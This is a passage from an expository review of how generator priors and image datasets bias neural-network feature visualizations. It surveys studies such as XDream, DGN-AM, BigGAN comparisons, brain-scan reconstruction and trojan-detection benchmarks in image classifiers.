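Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated a method that needs no gradient from the target. XDream is meant for neurons in living brains, where experimenters can record a response but cannot backpropagate, and Xiao and Kreiman used units in artificial networks as stand-ins. The default generator is again the one that inverts CaffeNet's fc6 layer. The search repeats a loop:

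- The generator turns 20 codes into 20 images.
- The target unit responds to each image, and its activation becomes the score of the corresponding code.
- A genetic algorithm breeds 20 new codes. It picks pairs of parents, with a preference for high scores, takes some entries from each parent and randomly alters some of the results.

After 500 rounds the unit has received 10,000 images. In the version described in the 2019 preprint, the chance that a code with score y becomes a parent is proportional to

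exp(s · (y − y_min)/σ_y)

where y_min is the lowest score in the round, σ_y is the standard deviation of the scores, and s, set to 2, controls how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten leaves these chances unchanged. XDream therefore avoids the scaling problem of the penalty methods.

Xiao and Kreiman report relative activation, a unit's response to the final synthesized image divided by its highest response to any of 1,431,167 ImageNet images. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, the highest activation from any of these images was 40.55 and the synthesized image produced 72.42, a relative activation of about 1.8. Among 10,000 randomly chosen photographs, the highest activation was 30.67, a relative activation of about 0.76.

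They sampled 100 units from each of four layers (early, middle, late and output) in CaffeNet and in five other architectures trained on ImageNet: ResNets with 152 and 269 layers, Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. In nearly every layer, the synthesized images excited the units significantly more than the best of 10,000 random photographs, and more than the best photograph in all of ImageNet. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 (p = 0.2) and Inception-ResNet-v2 (p = 0.09), where the advantage over the random photographs was not statistically significant.

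A generator built from CaffeNet could draw what excites units in other networks, even the output units of a 269-layer ResNet, which rules out a strong form of network bias. How much a network differs from CaffeNet does not alone explain the two exceptions, both in early layers, because later layers of the same networks responded well. The generator may be unable to draw some fine patterns that excite those early units, or the search may have missed them.

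A milder bias could still exist. A relative activation above 1 shows only that the search found an image that activated the unit more strongly than a finite set of photographs did, and a generator built from ResNet features might have produced even higher activations in ResNet. The search also did not always find the strongest image available. In CaffeNet's later layers, it reached higher final activations when it started from codes for a unit's best ImageNet photographs than when it started from codes for its worst.

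Relative activation also cannot rank the networks by how well the generator suits them. Its denominator is each unit's response to photographs, so a network whose units respond weakly to photographs will score high even if the generator gives it no advantage. Comparing two generators on the same unit avoids this problem.

### Generators that invert different layers

Xiao and Kreiman made such a comparison, described most fully in the 2019 preprint. They ran XDream with eight generators, each trained to invert a different layer of CaffeNet, and with raw pixels in place of a generator. They targeted an early layer, a late layer and the output layer of CaffeNet, as well as the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2.

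Generators for the fourth convolutional layer and above generally beat those for earlier layers. They worked about equally well, except that the output-layer generator was somewhat weaker. Raw pixels did poorly on most targets, but on CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, raw pixels and almost all the generators did about equally well. Because the same generators did well on different targets, Xiao and Kreiman suggest that the generator may not need tailoring to the unit under study.

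This supports using one generator for several layers and, more weakly, for two architectures. It is less informative about the choice of encoder, because all eight generators invert CaffeNet. If CaffeNet's features bias them all in the same way, comparing them will not reveal the bias. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that these generators may suit convolutional networks unusually well. The generator and target would then share similar features, so a unit's activation might rise almost linearly as the code changes. Xiao and Kreiman propose testing generators without such features, including BigGAN, a photorealistic generator trained on ImageNet.

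### Strong activation and recognizable content

XDream's success with very deep networks is compatible with the poorer pictures of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 in 2016, because Xiao and Kreiman measured how strongly the units responded, while the 2016 test judged how good the pictures looked. The DGN-AM paper reported no correlation between activation and recognizability, but this was an informal observation. It gave no figures and said that interpretability cannot be measured rigorously. Unconstrained search is an extreme case, since it produces static that activates units strongly but is unrecognizable.

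XDream's own images include a milder case. The image synthesized for CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" output had features reminiscent of loudspeakers but did not show a realistic object.

The layer comparisons support the same conclusion. The generator for the fifth convolutional layer gave only repeated fragments in the DGN-AM experiments, but in XDream it achieved activations similar to those of the fc6 generator. The search methods differed, so these were not the same pictures, but the ranking of the two generators could evidently depend on whether they were judged by eye or by activation score.

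A CaffeNet-based generator may therefore find images that strongly excite ResNet-50's units but are less recognizable than those it produces for CaffeNet's units. The 2016 result could also be due to network depth, which might not affect XDream in the same way because it doesn't use gradients. Both studies are compatible with either explanation. Neither measured whether the images were faithful, which is separate from how recognizable they are or how strongly they excite a unit. The crisp knitting in the earlier example would be easy to recognize and might excite the cane unit more than any photograph in the reference set, yet it would still mislead the viewer.

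### Crossing encoders with targets

To separate the explanations, researchers could build one generator from CaffeNet and another from ResNet-50, and use each on both networks. The generators would have the same training photographs, design, comparator and, as far as possible, length of code. Viewers would then try to name the class in each picture. The following percentages of correct answers are invented.

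| Generator built from | CaffeNet as target | ResNet-50 as target |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 80 | 50 |
| ResNet-50, if depth is the cause | 80 | 50 |
| ResNet-50, if network bias is the cause | 55 | 75 |

The CaffeNet generator alone gives 80 and 50, which is the ambiguous pattern from 2016. If depth impairs the gradient, ResNet-50's pictures suffer whichever generator draws them. If the generator favours its own encoder, changing the encoder reverses the order. Writing S(E, T) for the score of a generator with encoder E on target T, one can measure the bias as

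B = [S(CaffeNet, CaffeNet) − S(ResNet, CaffeNet)] − [S(CaffeNet, ResNet) − S(ResNet, ResNet)]

B is (80 − 80) − (50 − 50) = 0 in the depth case and (80 − 55) − (50 − 75) = 50 in the network bias case. B is also zero if ResNet-50's units respond most strongly to patterns that people cannot name, since that would lower the score under both generators.

The experimenter would also need to calculate B for relative activation, because a bias could appear in one score but not the other. Testing more encoders and targets would show whether the bias grows with the difference between architectures. The search algorithm also needs to be chosen carefully, because it can suit some targets better than others. In XDream, two alternatives to the genetic algorithm reached higher activations in CaffeNet's later layers and lower ones in its convolutional layers.

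Wang and Ponce (2026) carried out part of this design. They compared the fc6 generator, which they call DeePSim, with BigGAN, using units in convolutional networks and neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys as targets. BigGAN's images are much more like photographs. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, BigGAN's were about 10 from ImageNet and DeePSim's about 197. But DeePSim produced higher activations in every network layer they tested, including the final classification layer, with both gradient ascent and evolutionary searches.

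That result fits the suggestion that generators built on a convolutional network's features suit other convolutional networks. It also fits a simpler explanation, that DeePSim can produce a wider range of images than BigGAN. DeePSim's code has 4,096 numbers, while BigGAN's has 256. DeePSim also reconstructed random photographs much more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to produce objects whatever the photograph showed.

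The results differed for the monkeys' neurons. Wang and Ponce ran searches with both generators for the same recording site, and counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level.

| Visual area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (earliest) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT (latest of the three) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

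DeePSim's advantage shrinks from 100 percentage points in V1 to about 2 in PIT. A difference that affected all targets equally, such as one generator being easier to steer, would not produce this change. The DeePSim results show that V1 neurons are not hard to drive, but an experimenter who used only BigGAN might conclude that they are. For biological targets, at least, how well a prior works depends on the visual area being studied.

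The study doesn't establish that the encoder is responsible. DeePSim and BigGAN differ in architecture, training objective and features, and Wang and Ponce say they did not isolate which of these matters. They recommend varying the components one at a time. They scored the searches by neural response, not by how well people could recognize the results. The artificial targets in their study, in XDream and in the 2016 architecture test were all convolutional networks. None of the three therefore shows how a CaffeNet-based generator performs on a vision transformer, whose features may differ more from CaffeNet's than a ResNet's do.

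## Bias toward a dataset

DeePSim and BigGAN both learned from ImageNet photographs. A generator's training images can favour one target network over another even if its encoder does not. These images can affect which objects appear in a unit's picture, which things appear together, how the picture is framed, and what colours and how much fine detail it has.

### What a prior takes from its images

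ImageNet has no category for giraffes. Suppose a unit in a network trained on safari photographs responds to giraffes. A search with an ImageNet-based generator might return the closest thing the generator draws well, such as a leopard's coat, and the viewer would conclude that the unit detects big cats. Generators can sometimes draw objects that have no category, however, because they also learn to draw what appears in the background of their training images.

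Bias from objects that often appear together is harder to spot. According to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, grass in an image synthesized for the "lawn mower" unit is stronger evidence that the network has learned to use that context than grass in a photograph. This holds only if the generator could just as easily have left the grass out. A generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may draw grass under any mower, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit depends on grass.

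Editing a real photograph can show whether an association comes from the network or from the image prior. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got images of branches without birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of one on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The network itself had therefore learned to associate branches with birds.

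Framing covers an object's size, position and pose. A generator that has mostly learned close-ups may return a patch of fur for a unit that responds to a whole dog, leading the viewer to mistake the unit for a texture detector. DGN-AM's pictures for "table lamp" showed a single, centred lamp, but its pictures for dogs often showed blobs of texture. The DGN-AM paper tested whether the generator was at fault, using five classes whose pictures lacked a standard view. The standard-view photographs in each class were moved into a new class, and a network was trained on the resulting 1,005 classes. For the new classes, the same generator produced entire school buses and terriers standing on their feet. For the classes left with the remaining photographs, it produced much the same fragments and odd angles as before.

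The generator could therefore draw both kinds of framing, and the target network determined which one appeared. The difference in framing may come from the training photographs, where standard views make up only 2% of the school buses and 4% of the Irish terriers, compared with 31% of the table lamps and 49% of the bramblings (a kind of finch). But all these photographs come from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a framing that is rare there, such as an aerial view.

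Colour and fine detail can mislead in the same way. If a unit responds to the outline of a leaf in any colour, a generator trained on daylight photographs will probably make the leaf green, and the viewer will add "green" to the description of the unit. A prior that doesn't use a generator can also have this bias, for instance if it constrains the image to match ImageNet's average frequency spectrum. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes a search that penalizes the sum of the pixel values to promote dark backgrounds. This suits images of nerve cells, but it means that a dark background in the result isn't evidence that the network's features require one.

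### Scenes, actions and faces

The DGN-AM paper tested its ImageNet-based fc6 generator on two networks trained on other data. The first was an AlexNet trained on 2.5 million photographs from the MIT Places dataset to classify 205 types of scene, which it did with 50.1% accuracy. The images generated for its output units showed clear, recognizable scenes.

The experimenters could partly check whether the pictures for this network's hidden units were faithful. Other researchers had already slid a patch across photographs, recorded where covering the image lowered a unit's activation, and asked people to name what the important regions had in common. The synthesized pictures led to the same conclusions about units in the fifth layer. The pictures for a unit labelled as a detector of television screens also showed people on television. Because the labels came from photographs, without the generator,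 this agreement is better evidence of faithfulness than the clarity of the scenes, although the experimenters judged the match by eye.

The second target was the action-recognition network, whose pictures were less sharp. It was trained on UCF-101, a dataset of 13,320 videos in 101 classes of human action, and it processed each frame separately. The experimenters offered two explanations that could both be true: the network's design was a hybrid of CaffeNet and another classifier, and its training images focused on people doing things, whereas ImageNet focuses on objects.

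| Design of the target | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet or AlexNet | clearest pictures | Places: good |
| Hybrid action network | not tested | UCF-101: less sharp |

The UCF-101 test changes both the network's design and the data, so either could explain the blur. Training an ordinary CaffeNet on UCF-101 frames would help to separate them. If its pictures were sharp, the hybrid design would be the more likely cause. Equally blurred pictures would point to the data, though the problem might be the small number of videos rather than their content, since CaffeNets trained on fewer ImageNet photographs also gave worse pictures. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues cite both tests as evidence that the ImageNet prior generalizes well. The Places result supports that view more strongly than the UCF-101 result does.

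Faces were a clearer weakness of DGN-AM. The experimenters compared it with an older method on hidden units of a CaffeNet trained on ImageNet. The older method starts from an average of real photographs and penalizes total variation. The two methods often agreed about what a unit detects, and DGN-AM usually gave more realistic colour and texture, but it drew the faces of people and other animals poorly for units in the fourth, fifth and sixth layers. Both methods visualized the same units, so the fault probably lies with DGN-AM's generator or its search. Someone who saw only its pictures might not realize that these units respond to faces.

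The training photographs are less clearly to blame. ImageNet's lack of a general category for people might explain poor human faces, but DGN-AM also drew animal faces poorly, even though ImageNet has many classes of dogs. The fc6 code may not preserve the exact arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. The generator can draw faces, however. Nguyen and colleagues report that neuroscientists used DGN-AM on neurons in macaques and obtained images that resembled monkeys and the nurses the animals often met.

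### Crossing ImageNet with Places

In 2020, Xiao and Kreiman trained a second generator, of the same design as the usual one, on Places365, a later version of the Places scene collection with 365 classes. They used each generator with XDream to visualize both CaffeNet and PlacesCNN, which has the same architecture but was trained on the 205-class version.

| Generator trained on | CaffeNet (ImageNet) | PlacesCNN (Places) |
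|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | strong activation | strong activation |
| Places365 | similarly strong | similarly strong |

With the ImageNet generator, the synthesized images excited PlacesCNN's units significantly more than any ImageNet photograph in all four layers tested (p < 10⁻⁶). This comparison is somewhat lenient because a unit that detects a type of scene may have no good match among photographs of objects, a problem that the comparison between generators avoids.

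The crossing is therefore good evidence against a large dataset bias in activation. Xiao and Kreiman plot the results but don't quantify the differences, so a small bias remains possible. They built the second generator with a pretrained classifier from the Places project. If that classifier was the encoder, the photographs and the encoder's training data changed together, and their effects could have partly cancelled out.

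Images that activate a unit equally can also look different and lead viewers to different conclusions about what the unit detects. Suppose the "hotel room" unit reaches an activation of 60 with both generators, but one produces a bed with a quilt and the other produces a furnished room with a window. The scores would show no bias, but a viewer of the first image would conclude that the unit detects bedding, and a viewer of the second would conclude that it detects rooms.

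Xiao and Kreiman's other experiments suggest that two generators might lead to different images for the same unit. Searches for the same unit from different random starts ended in different images with similar activations. When they blended the codes of two such images, the halfway image excited units in fc6 and the output layer less than either original did. A unit may thus have several separate groups of images that strongly activate it. Xiao and Kreiman caution that an optimal image doesn't separate the features that a unit responds to from those that make no difference to it, or from the effects of context.

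### An ImageNet generator reused for Places

Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, looked at the images as well as the scores. Their generator was BigGAN, which takes two inputs, a class embedding c of 128 numbers that normally selects one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a random code z that varies the picture within the class. Li and colleagues kept the generator fixed and searched for a new embedding for each of 50 randomly chosen Places365 classes. The search maximized

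E_z[log P(y = y_c | G(c, z))]

where P is a ResNet-18 classifier trained on Places365 and y_c is the desired class. The average over random codes means that the embedding has to produce the right kind of scene in general, and not just in one picture. For comparison, they took the ImageNet class whose BigGAN pictures the classifier most often assigned to the desired scene.

The closest ImageNet class to "hotel room" was "quilt", whose images mostly showed beds with blankets. The new embedding added lamps and windows. For "plaza", the closest class was "parking meter", and the new embedding replaced the meters with open squares that had buildings and people in the background. BigGAN had no class for either scene, but it had learned enough from the surroundings of ImageNet's objects to generate both.

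| Images | FID (distance from real Places images) | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Closest ImageNet class | 53.15 | 17% |
| New embeddings | 41.25 | 49% |
| Real Places photographs | not applicable | 57% |

The 49% for the new embeddings is probably inflated, because the classifier that scored the pictures appears to be the same ResNet-18 that guided the search. Their FID of 41.25 is an average of five trials, two of which have exactly the same value, 38.39, as the average from a separate experiment on ImageNet classes. This looks like a copying error. Without those two trials, the average is about 43.2, still well below 53.15. A second set of five trials with a different starting point averaged 42.28.

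Li and colleagues also found that BigGAN's images can be less varied than the photographs it learned from. Its pictures of nematodes were mostly green worms on black, although ImageNet's nematodes vary in colour and background. A smaller BigGAN drew mainly tiny parachutes in the sky, but with a new embedding it also drew close-ups. For "window screen", BigGAN drew unrecognizable patterns with the original embedding and a variety of recognizable screens with a new one. In these cases, the generator could draw the missing content, and only the original embedding kept it from appearing. If someone visualized a "parachute" unit by searching only over z, the framing could therefore come from the embedding.

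ImageNet and Places differ in their objects, object combinations and framing, but both consist of ordinary photographs with similar colours and fine detail. A prior's success in moving between them is therefore weak evidence that it would work on X-rays, satellite images or drawings. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such a move with these kinds of images. The nerve-cell search fits its prior to a medical domain but doesn't test a photographic prior there. Newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion in *DEXTER* (2025), are trained on a much broader range of images, but that training data can still be biased toward some content.

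### Pictures reconstructed from brain activity

In a related case, research that uses brain scans to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at, the generator and the choice of test images largely determine what appears. One model translates brain activity into features of the picture, and a generator turns those features into an image. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such methods that use text-guided diffusion models as generators. Both had given impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans.

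Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the text descriptions of the pictures in that dataset and found only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, which the training and test pictures shared. A method could therefore do well by recognizing the cluster and having the generator produce a typical member. To test whether the translation captured more than the cluster, they compared the predicted features with those of the correct test picture and of 8,859 training pictures. The correct picture was almost never the best match.

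They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data. For test pictures from the missing cluster, the predicted features often matched the right cluster in 0% of cases, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The mathematics of the translation helps to explain this. A linear model of the common type (ridge regression) predicts the features of a new picture as

ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ are the features of the i-th training picture and mᵢ is a weight that depends on the brain activity. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of training features. If these features occupy a few tight clusters, the model can't predict a feature direction that is absent from all of them. In simulations, prediction of new content improved as the training data covered more clusters.

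The generators made these failures hard to see. On another dataset, designed to avoid overlap between training and test images, the two methods turned simple geometric shapes into realistic pictures that looked little like them. An older method without text-guided diffusion reproduced the shapes much more faithfully. Even when given a picture's true features, the generators produced images similar in subject but not in appearance.

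Selecting among generated images can make the results look even better. One of the two original studies generated five images for each test picture and kept the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data so it contained no information about which picture the person had seen, applied the same selection, and still obtained convincing matches.

Activation maximization avoids that part of the problem because it has no model that translates brain activity into features. But a text-guided generator could just as easily produce a realistic object for a unit that responds most strongly to a plain triangle, and picking the most convincing result would then hide the error.

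### Photographs in place of synthesized images

Researchers can avoid generators by looking at the photographs that activate a unit most. These photographs contain nothing added by a generator, but the result still depends on the collection searched. If the collection has no photograph of the object that would activate the unit most, the search returns the best available substitute, much as a generator does. Nguyen and colleagues add that the usual set of nine top photographs may show only one of several things that activate a unit.

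Xiao and Kreiman compared equal numbers of photographs drawn from all of ImageNet and from only 10 of its categories. In CaffeNet's later layers, the strongest photograph from the 10 categories excited the units significantly less than the strongest from all of ImageNet, probably because 10 categories contain too little variety.

The choice of image dataset can also change what a unit appears to detect. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used NetDissect to name the units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. NetDissect matches a unit's active regions to objects that people have marked in photographs. They ran it once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, and 60 of 123 units received very different names. One unit was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

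The network was identical both times, so the difference came from the images and their labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different mixes of content are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The researchers considered whether the units respond to both concepts, but the concept assigned using one dataset usually scored below NetDissect's threshold in the other.

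Photographs are more practical because swapping one collection for another is much easier than training a new generator. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection that resembles the target network's own training data. This works for a single network, but when comparing an ImageNet network with a Places network, a shared collection may suit one better than the other, and separate collections could make the networks look different in ways they aren't.

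## Telling what the network prefers from what the prior prefers

A synthesized image has two causes, the target network and the prior, so the image alone cannot show which of them put a given feature there. Take the grass under a lawn mower. Let x⁺ be the highest-scoring image with grass and x⁻ the highest-scoring image without it. If the search finds the best image overall, the picture shows grass whenever

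[a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)] + w · [log p(x⁺) − log p(x⁻)] > 0

where w is the weight of the prior. The first bracket, Δa for short, is the activation that the unit gains from the grass. The second, Δlog p, measures how much more likely the image with grass is under the prior. The picture reveals only that the sum is positive, and very different units meet that condition:

| Source of the grass | Δa | w · Δlog p | Sum |
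|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prior alone | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Prior against the network | −2 | 5 | 3 |

In the last row the unit responds more strongly without grass, as network N did with stripes in the stripes-and-dots example. Repeating the search from other random starts doesn't separate these cases, because every run maximizes the same sum. An experimenter has to change the network and keep the prior, change the prior and keep the network, or plant a preference in the network to know the right answer beforehand.

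### Altered training photographs

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports an experiment that varied the network being visualized. The experimenters trained three CaffeNet networks on 2,000 classes each, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing modified ones. For the first network, they modified the photographs by cutting each one into quarters and rearranging the quarters at random. For the second, they reordered the colour channels from red, green and blue to blue, red and green. For the third, they blurred the photographs. They visualized the output units of all three networks with the usual fc6 generator.

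A unit's preference can override the generator's prior. Units for ordinary classes often gave coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours, while units for modified classes gave cut-up objects, objects in the swapped colours and objects with washed-out detail. The generator was trained only on intact, sharp, normally coloured photographs, so any preference of its own should have worked against the results for the modified classes. Each network contained both groups of units, so differences in depth or architecture can't explain the contrast between them.

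The prior may still add something to the pictures of an ordinary network. In these experiments, the modification was the only difference between a class and its unmodified twin, so training strongly pushed the units to respond to it. An ordinary network is never trained to distinguish a whole brambling from a cut-up one. The numbers below are invented, and each compares the whole bird with the cut-up one.

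| Unit | Δa | w · Δlog p | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cut-up brambling", 2,000 classes | −8 | 3 | cut-up bird |
| "Brambling", 2,000 classes | 8 | 3 | whole bird |
| "Brambling", ordinary network | 0 | 3 | whole bird |

The first two rows match what the experimenters found. In the third, the arrangement of the parts doesn't affect the unit's activation, and the whole bird comes only from the prior. The DGN-AM paper cites the altered-training results as evidence that ordinary CaffeNet units capture the global structure of objects, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that such classifiers learn only distinctive colours and textures. The results are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. A more direct check would be to cut up photographs of bramblings, feed them to the ordinary network and measure how far the unit's activation falls.

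The outcome also depends on the generator. Wang and Ponce note that the fc6 generator can produce scrambled and colour-inverted images, while BigGAN does not readily produce images without objects. If BigGAN cannot generate a cut-up bird, optimizing an image for a unit that responds most strongly to one would still yield a whole bird. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2016 experiment with a more restrictive generator.

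The DGN-AM paper's test of standard views has a similar limit. The test gave views such as an entire school bus their own classes, but the new school bus class started from only about 26 photographs. The experimenters brought each new class up to the usual size with data augmentation, which makes altered copies of photographs. The network therefore learned from many versions of a few photographs and had to tell them apart from all other school buses, which probably gave the class's unit an unusually strong preference for that view.

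The share of standard views among the training photographs also doesn't fully explain which ordinary classes gave standard pictures. Standard views made up 18% of the cup photographs and 19% of the joystick photographs, yet the generated pictures often showed the standard view of joysticks and did not show that of cups. Some other factor must matter too, perhaps how easily the generator produces each object.

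Snapshots of a single network during training offer another comparison in which only the weights change. The experimenters visualized a CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps. Early pictures for the "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue ocean, and by around 300,000 steps they showed the clothing itself. Since the generator stayed the same, the change must come from the network. The generator might still have contributed to the people and the ocean in the early pictures, because it could have drawn a beach scene for a unit that responded only to patches of skin colour and blue.

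### Networks with random weights

If visualizations of a network with random weights show faces or flowers, the prior is the likely source, because the network has learned nothing about either. But the network may also contribute, since untrained networks have preferences too, as Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*.

Some units in AlexNet prefer faces even when its convolutional layers have random weights. In a test with greyscale images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, an average of 250 of the fifth layer's 43,264 units (counting each position in a channel as a separate unit) responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. These units also preferred faces from collections that had not been used to select them. They didn't respond more to scrambled faces than to other objects, so they were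 not simply detecting eyes or mouths.

Baek and colleagues then made pictures of the units' preferred inputs in two ways. One was XDream with a generator trained on ImageNet. The other, reverse correlation, uses no trained generator:

1. Show the network 2,500 images of bright and dark blobs at random positions.
2. Add the images together, each weighted by the unit's response to it.
3. Add new blobs to the result and repeat the procedure, 100 times in all.

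With both methods, the pictures for face units had a face-like arrangement, and the pictures for flower units looked like flowers. Pictures for units with no preferred class lacked the face-like arrangement. Baek and colleagues correlated each picture, pixel by pixel, with the 200 face images they had used to select the units. Pictures from face units had significantly higher correlations than pictures from units for hands, horns, flowers or chairs. Some differences were modest, with effect sizes as low as 0.16 for reverse correlation and 0.24 for XDream.

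If the ImageNet prior imposed faces on everything, the flower units' pictures would show faces too. The difference between the groups therefore comes from the units. The reverse correlation pictures, which use no photographs in their prior, support this, but only for the broad arrangement of light and dark, which is what both the blobs and the pixel correlation can capture. Skin texture or fine facial detail in an XDream picture has no such support and could come from the generator.

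A face in a picture from an untrained network does not prove that the prior is biased, because the random weights may have produced a unit that prefers faces. Baek and colleagues found units in untrained networks that were selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An experimenter learns more by first measuring the preferences of several units in the same untrained network with photographs, then comparing the pictures those units produce.

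Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNet on three different datasets: 500 ImageNet classes without recognizable faces, the original ImageNet, and ImageNet with added faces. Reverse correlation gave a clear face for a face unit when the training images included faces and a disrupted one when they didn't. As in the DGN-AM experiments, the pictures followed the training data, but here the prior itself was not trained on any data.

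Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, visualized randomly chosen neurons in five vision transformers of the same design, trained with different data and objectives. The visualizations showed simple patterns in the early layers of all five. In later layers, three of the models appeared sensitive to particular textures, one (CLIP, trained to match images with captions) to recognizable things, and one (DINOv2) to complex abstract shapes.

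The same work includes a transformer with random weights, but not in its comparison of pictures, which covers only the five trained models. Ramtoula and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, for tasks such as reading house numbers, and used the random transformer to measure how much accuracy is possible without pretraining. The five trained models share a design and were visualized with the same technique, so the differences in their later layers most likely reflect training. The simple patterns that all five share in their early layers could come from training, the architecture or the prior. If the random transformer also produced these patterns, they would come from the architecture or the prior, and if it didn't, they would come from training.

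### Planted triggers

Altering the training data gives a network a known preference across a whole class. A trojan is a narrower association, planted on purpose, that makes the network give a specific wrong answer whenever a specific trigger appears in an image. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 and measured how well people could identify the triggers from synthesized images.

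There were four triggers of each type:

- A small image pasted into the photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases.
- A texture applied to the whole photograph, such as elephant skin, which led to "ice cream" in 100% of cases.
- An object that happened to be in the photograph, such as a fork, which led to "cicada" in 30.8% of cases.

To plant the first two types, Casper and colleagues altered one training photograph in 3,000 and gave it the wrong label. For the third, they changed only the labels of about one photograph in 1,500 that already contained the object. Accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

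Casper and colleagues then used each of nine methods to produce 100 pictures per trojan and kept the 10 that best met that method's objective. For each method, a separate group of 100 people saw the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

| Method | What shapes the images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output or inner units, Fourier | search over waves | among the worst |
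| TABOR | penalties on the trigger's size and strength | among the worst |
| Inner units, CPPN | small network that computes colour from position | in between |
| Adversarial patch | total variation, random placement | in between |
| Output unit, CPPN | small network that computes colour from position | among the best |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | trained image generator | among the best |
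| SNAFUE | patches from natural images | among the best |

No method led people to the right trigger more than half of the time on average, and none worked for the textures. With 100 people per group, the standard error of each score is at most 5 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two methods on one trigger could be due to chance.

The two searches for the output unit are the cleanest test of the prior. Both used the same software to visualize the same unit in the same network, but they represented the image differently. People found triggers comparatively well with the CPPN, while Casper and colleagues saw no compelling evidence of success with the Fourier representation. The network had learned the associations, so a viewer who relied on the Fourier images would have missed them because of the prior. The other methods are harder to compare because most of them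 optimize a patch placed on other images, which changes the objective as well as the prior.

However, a picture can miss the trigger and still be faithful to the network. The "cicada" unit still responds to cicadas, so a picture of a cicada would be faithful even though it wouldn't help find the fork. This matters most for the object triggers, which worked in only 31% to 43% of cases. The benchmark also measures only whether the planted feature appears recognizably. It doesn't measure features the prior adds, such as a leaf under the cicada, so a method could score well while adding many of them.

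SNAFUE can check for such additions. It starts with patches made by a generator, then searches a collection of natural image patches for those that produce the most similar activations in the target network. It keeps the natural patches that most reliably cause the wrong answer when pasted into other photographs. Casper and colleagues designed it partly because a synthesized patch may work through hidden patterns rather than the object a person sees in it. A natural patch of a fork contains nothing that the generator drew, so if it causes the error, it supports the fork hypothesis independently of the generator. The hypothesis still has to come from the generator's patches, so SNAFUE will not test a trigger that they cannot suggest.

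Different methods succeeded on different triggers, in ways that were hard to predict. People who saw pictures from all nine methods did best overall, although the advantage was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues attribute the benefit to the methods' different priors and recommend using several methods.

### One neuron, two generators

If two unlike priors lead to the same feature, the feature more likely comes from the unit than from the priors. Recordings from monkeys make this comparison possible for neurons in the brain. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a single generator to evolve images that excited neurons in macaque visual cortex more than large numbers of natural images did. The more a new image resembled the evolved one, the more strongly the neuron tended to respond to it. The evolved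 images therefore carried information about the neurons, but a single generator could not show which parts of an image mattered to them.

Wang and Ponce (2026) compared DeePSim (the fc6 generator) and BigGAN by running a search with each at the same time on the same recording site. They mixed the images from both searches in random order so that tiredness or a drifting electrode would affect the two equally. They showed each image for 100 milliseconds and used the firing rate as its score. After excluding short or unstable sessions, they had 154 pairs of searches.

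For one site in PIT, the furthest along the visual pathway of the three areas studied, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The final images excited the site about equally (p = 0.33). Both contain a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in BigGAN's image. Someone who saw only that image might have reported a neuron that responds to birds. Comparing the two makes the curved edge a better candidate for what the site prefers, and the rest of the bird probably came from BigGAN.

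To test whether such overlap was more than coincidence, Wang and Ponce divided the images into a 13-by-13 grid. At each position, they measured how well AlexNet's features predicted the neuron's responses, which gave a map of the regions that seemed to matter. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and 0.004 when from different sites (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷).

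The overlap is real but small. When the images were compared using the features of a ResNet-50, pairs from the same site had an average overall similarity of 0.414 and mismatched pairs 0.397, a difference of about a fifth of the standard deviation among the pairs. Most of what a viewer sees in either image evidently depends on the generator, on chance or on other things that the neuron responds to. Wang and Ponce also found that, in artificial networks, images from one unit resembled each other more than images from different units.

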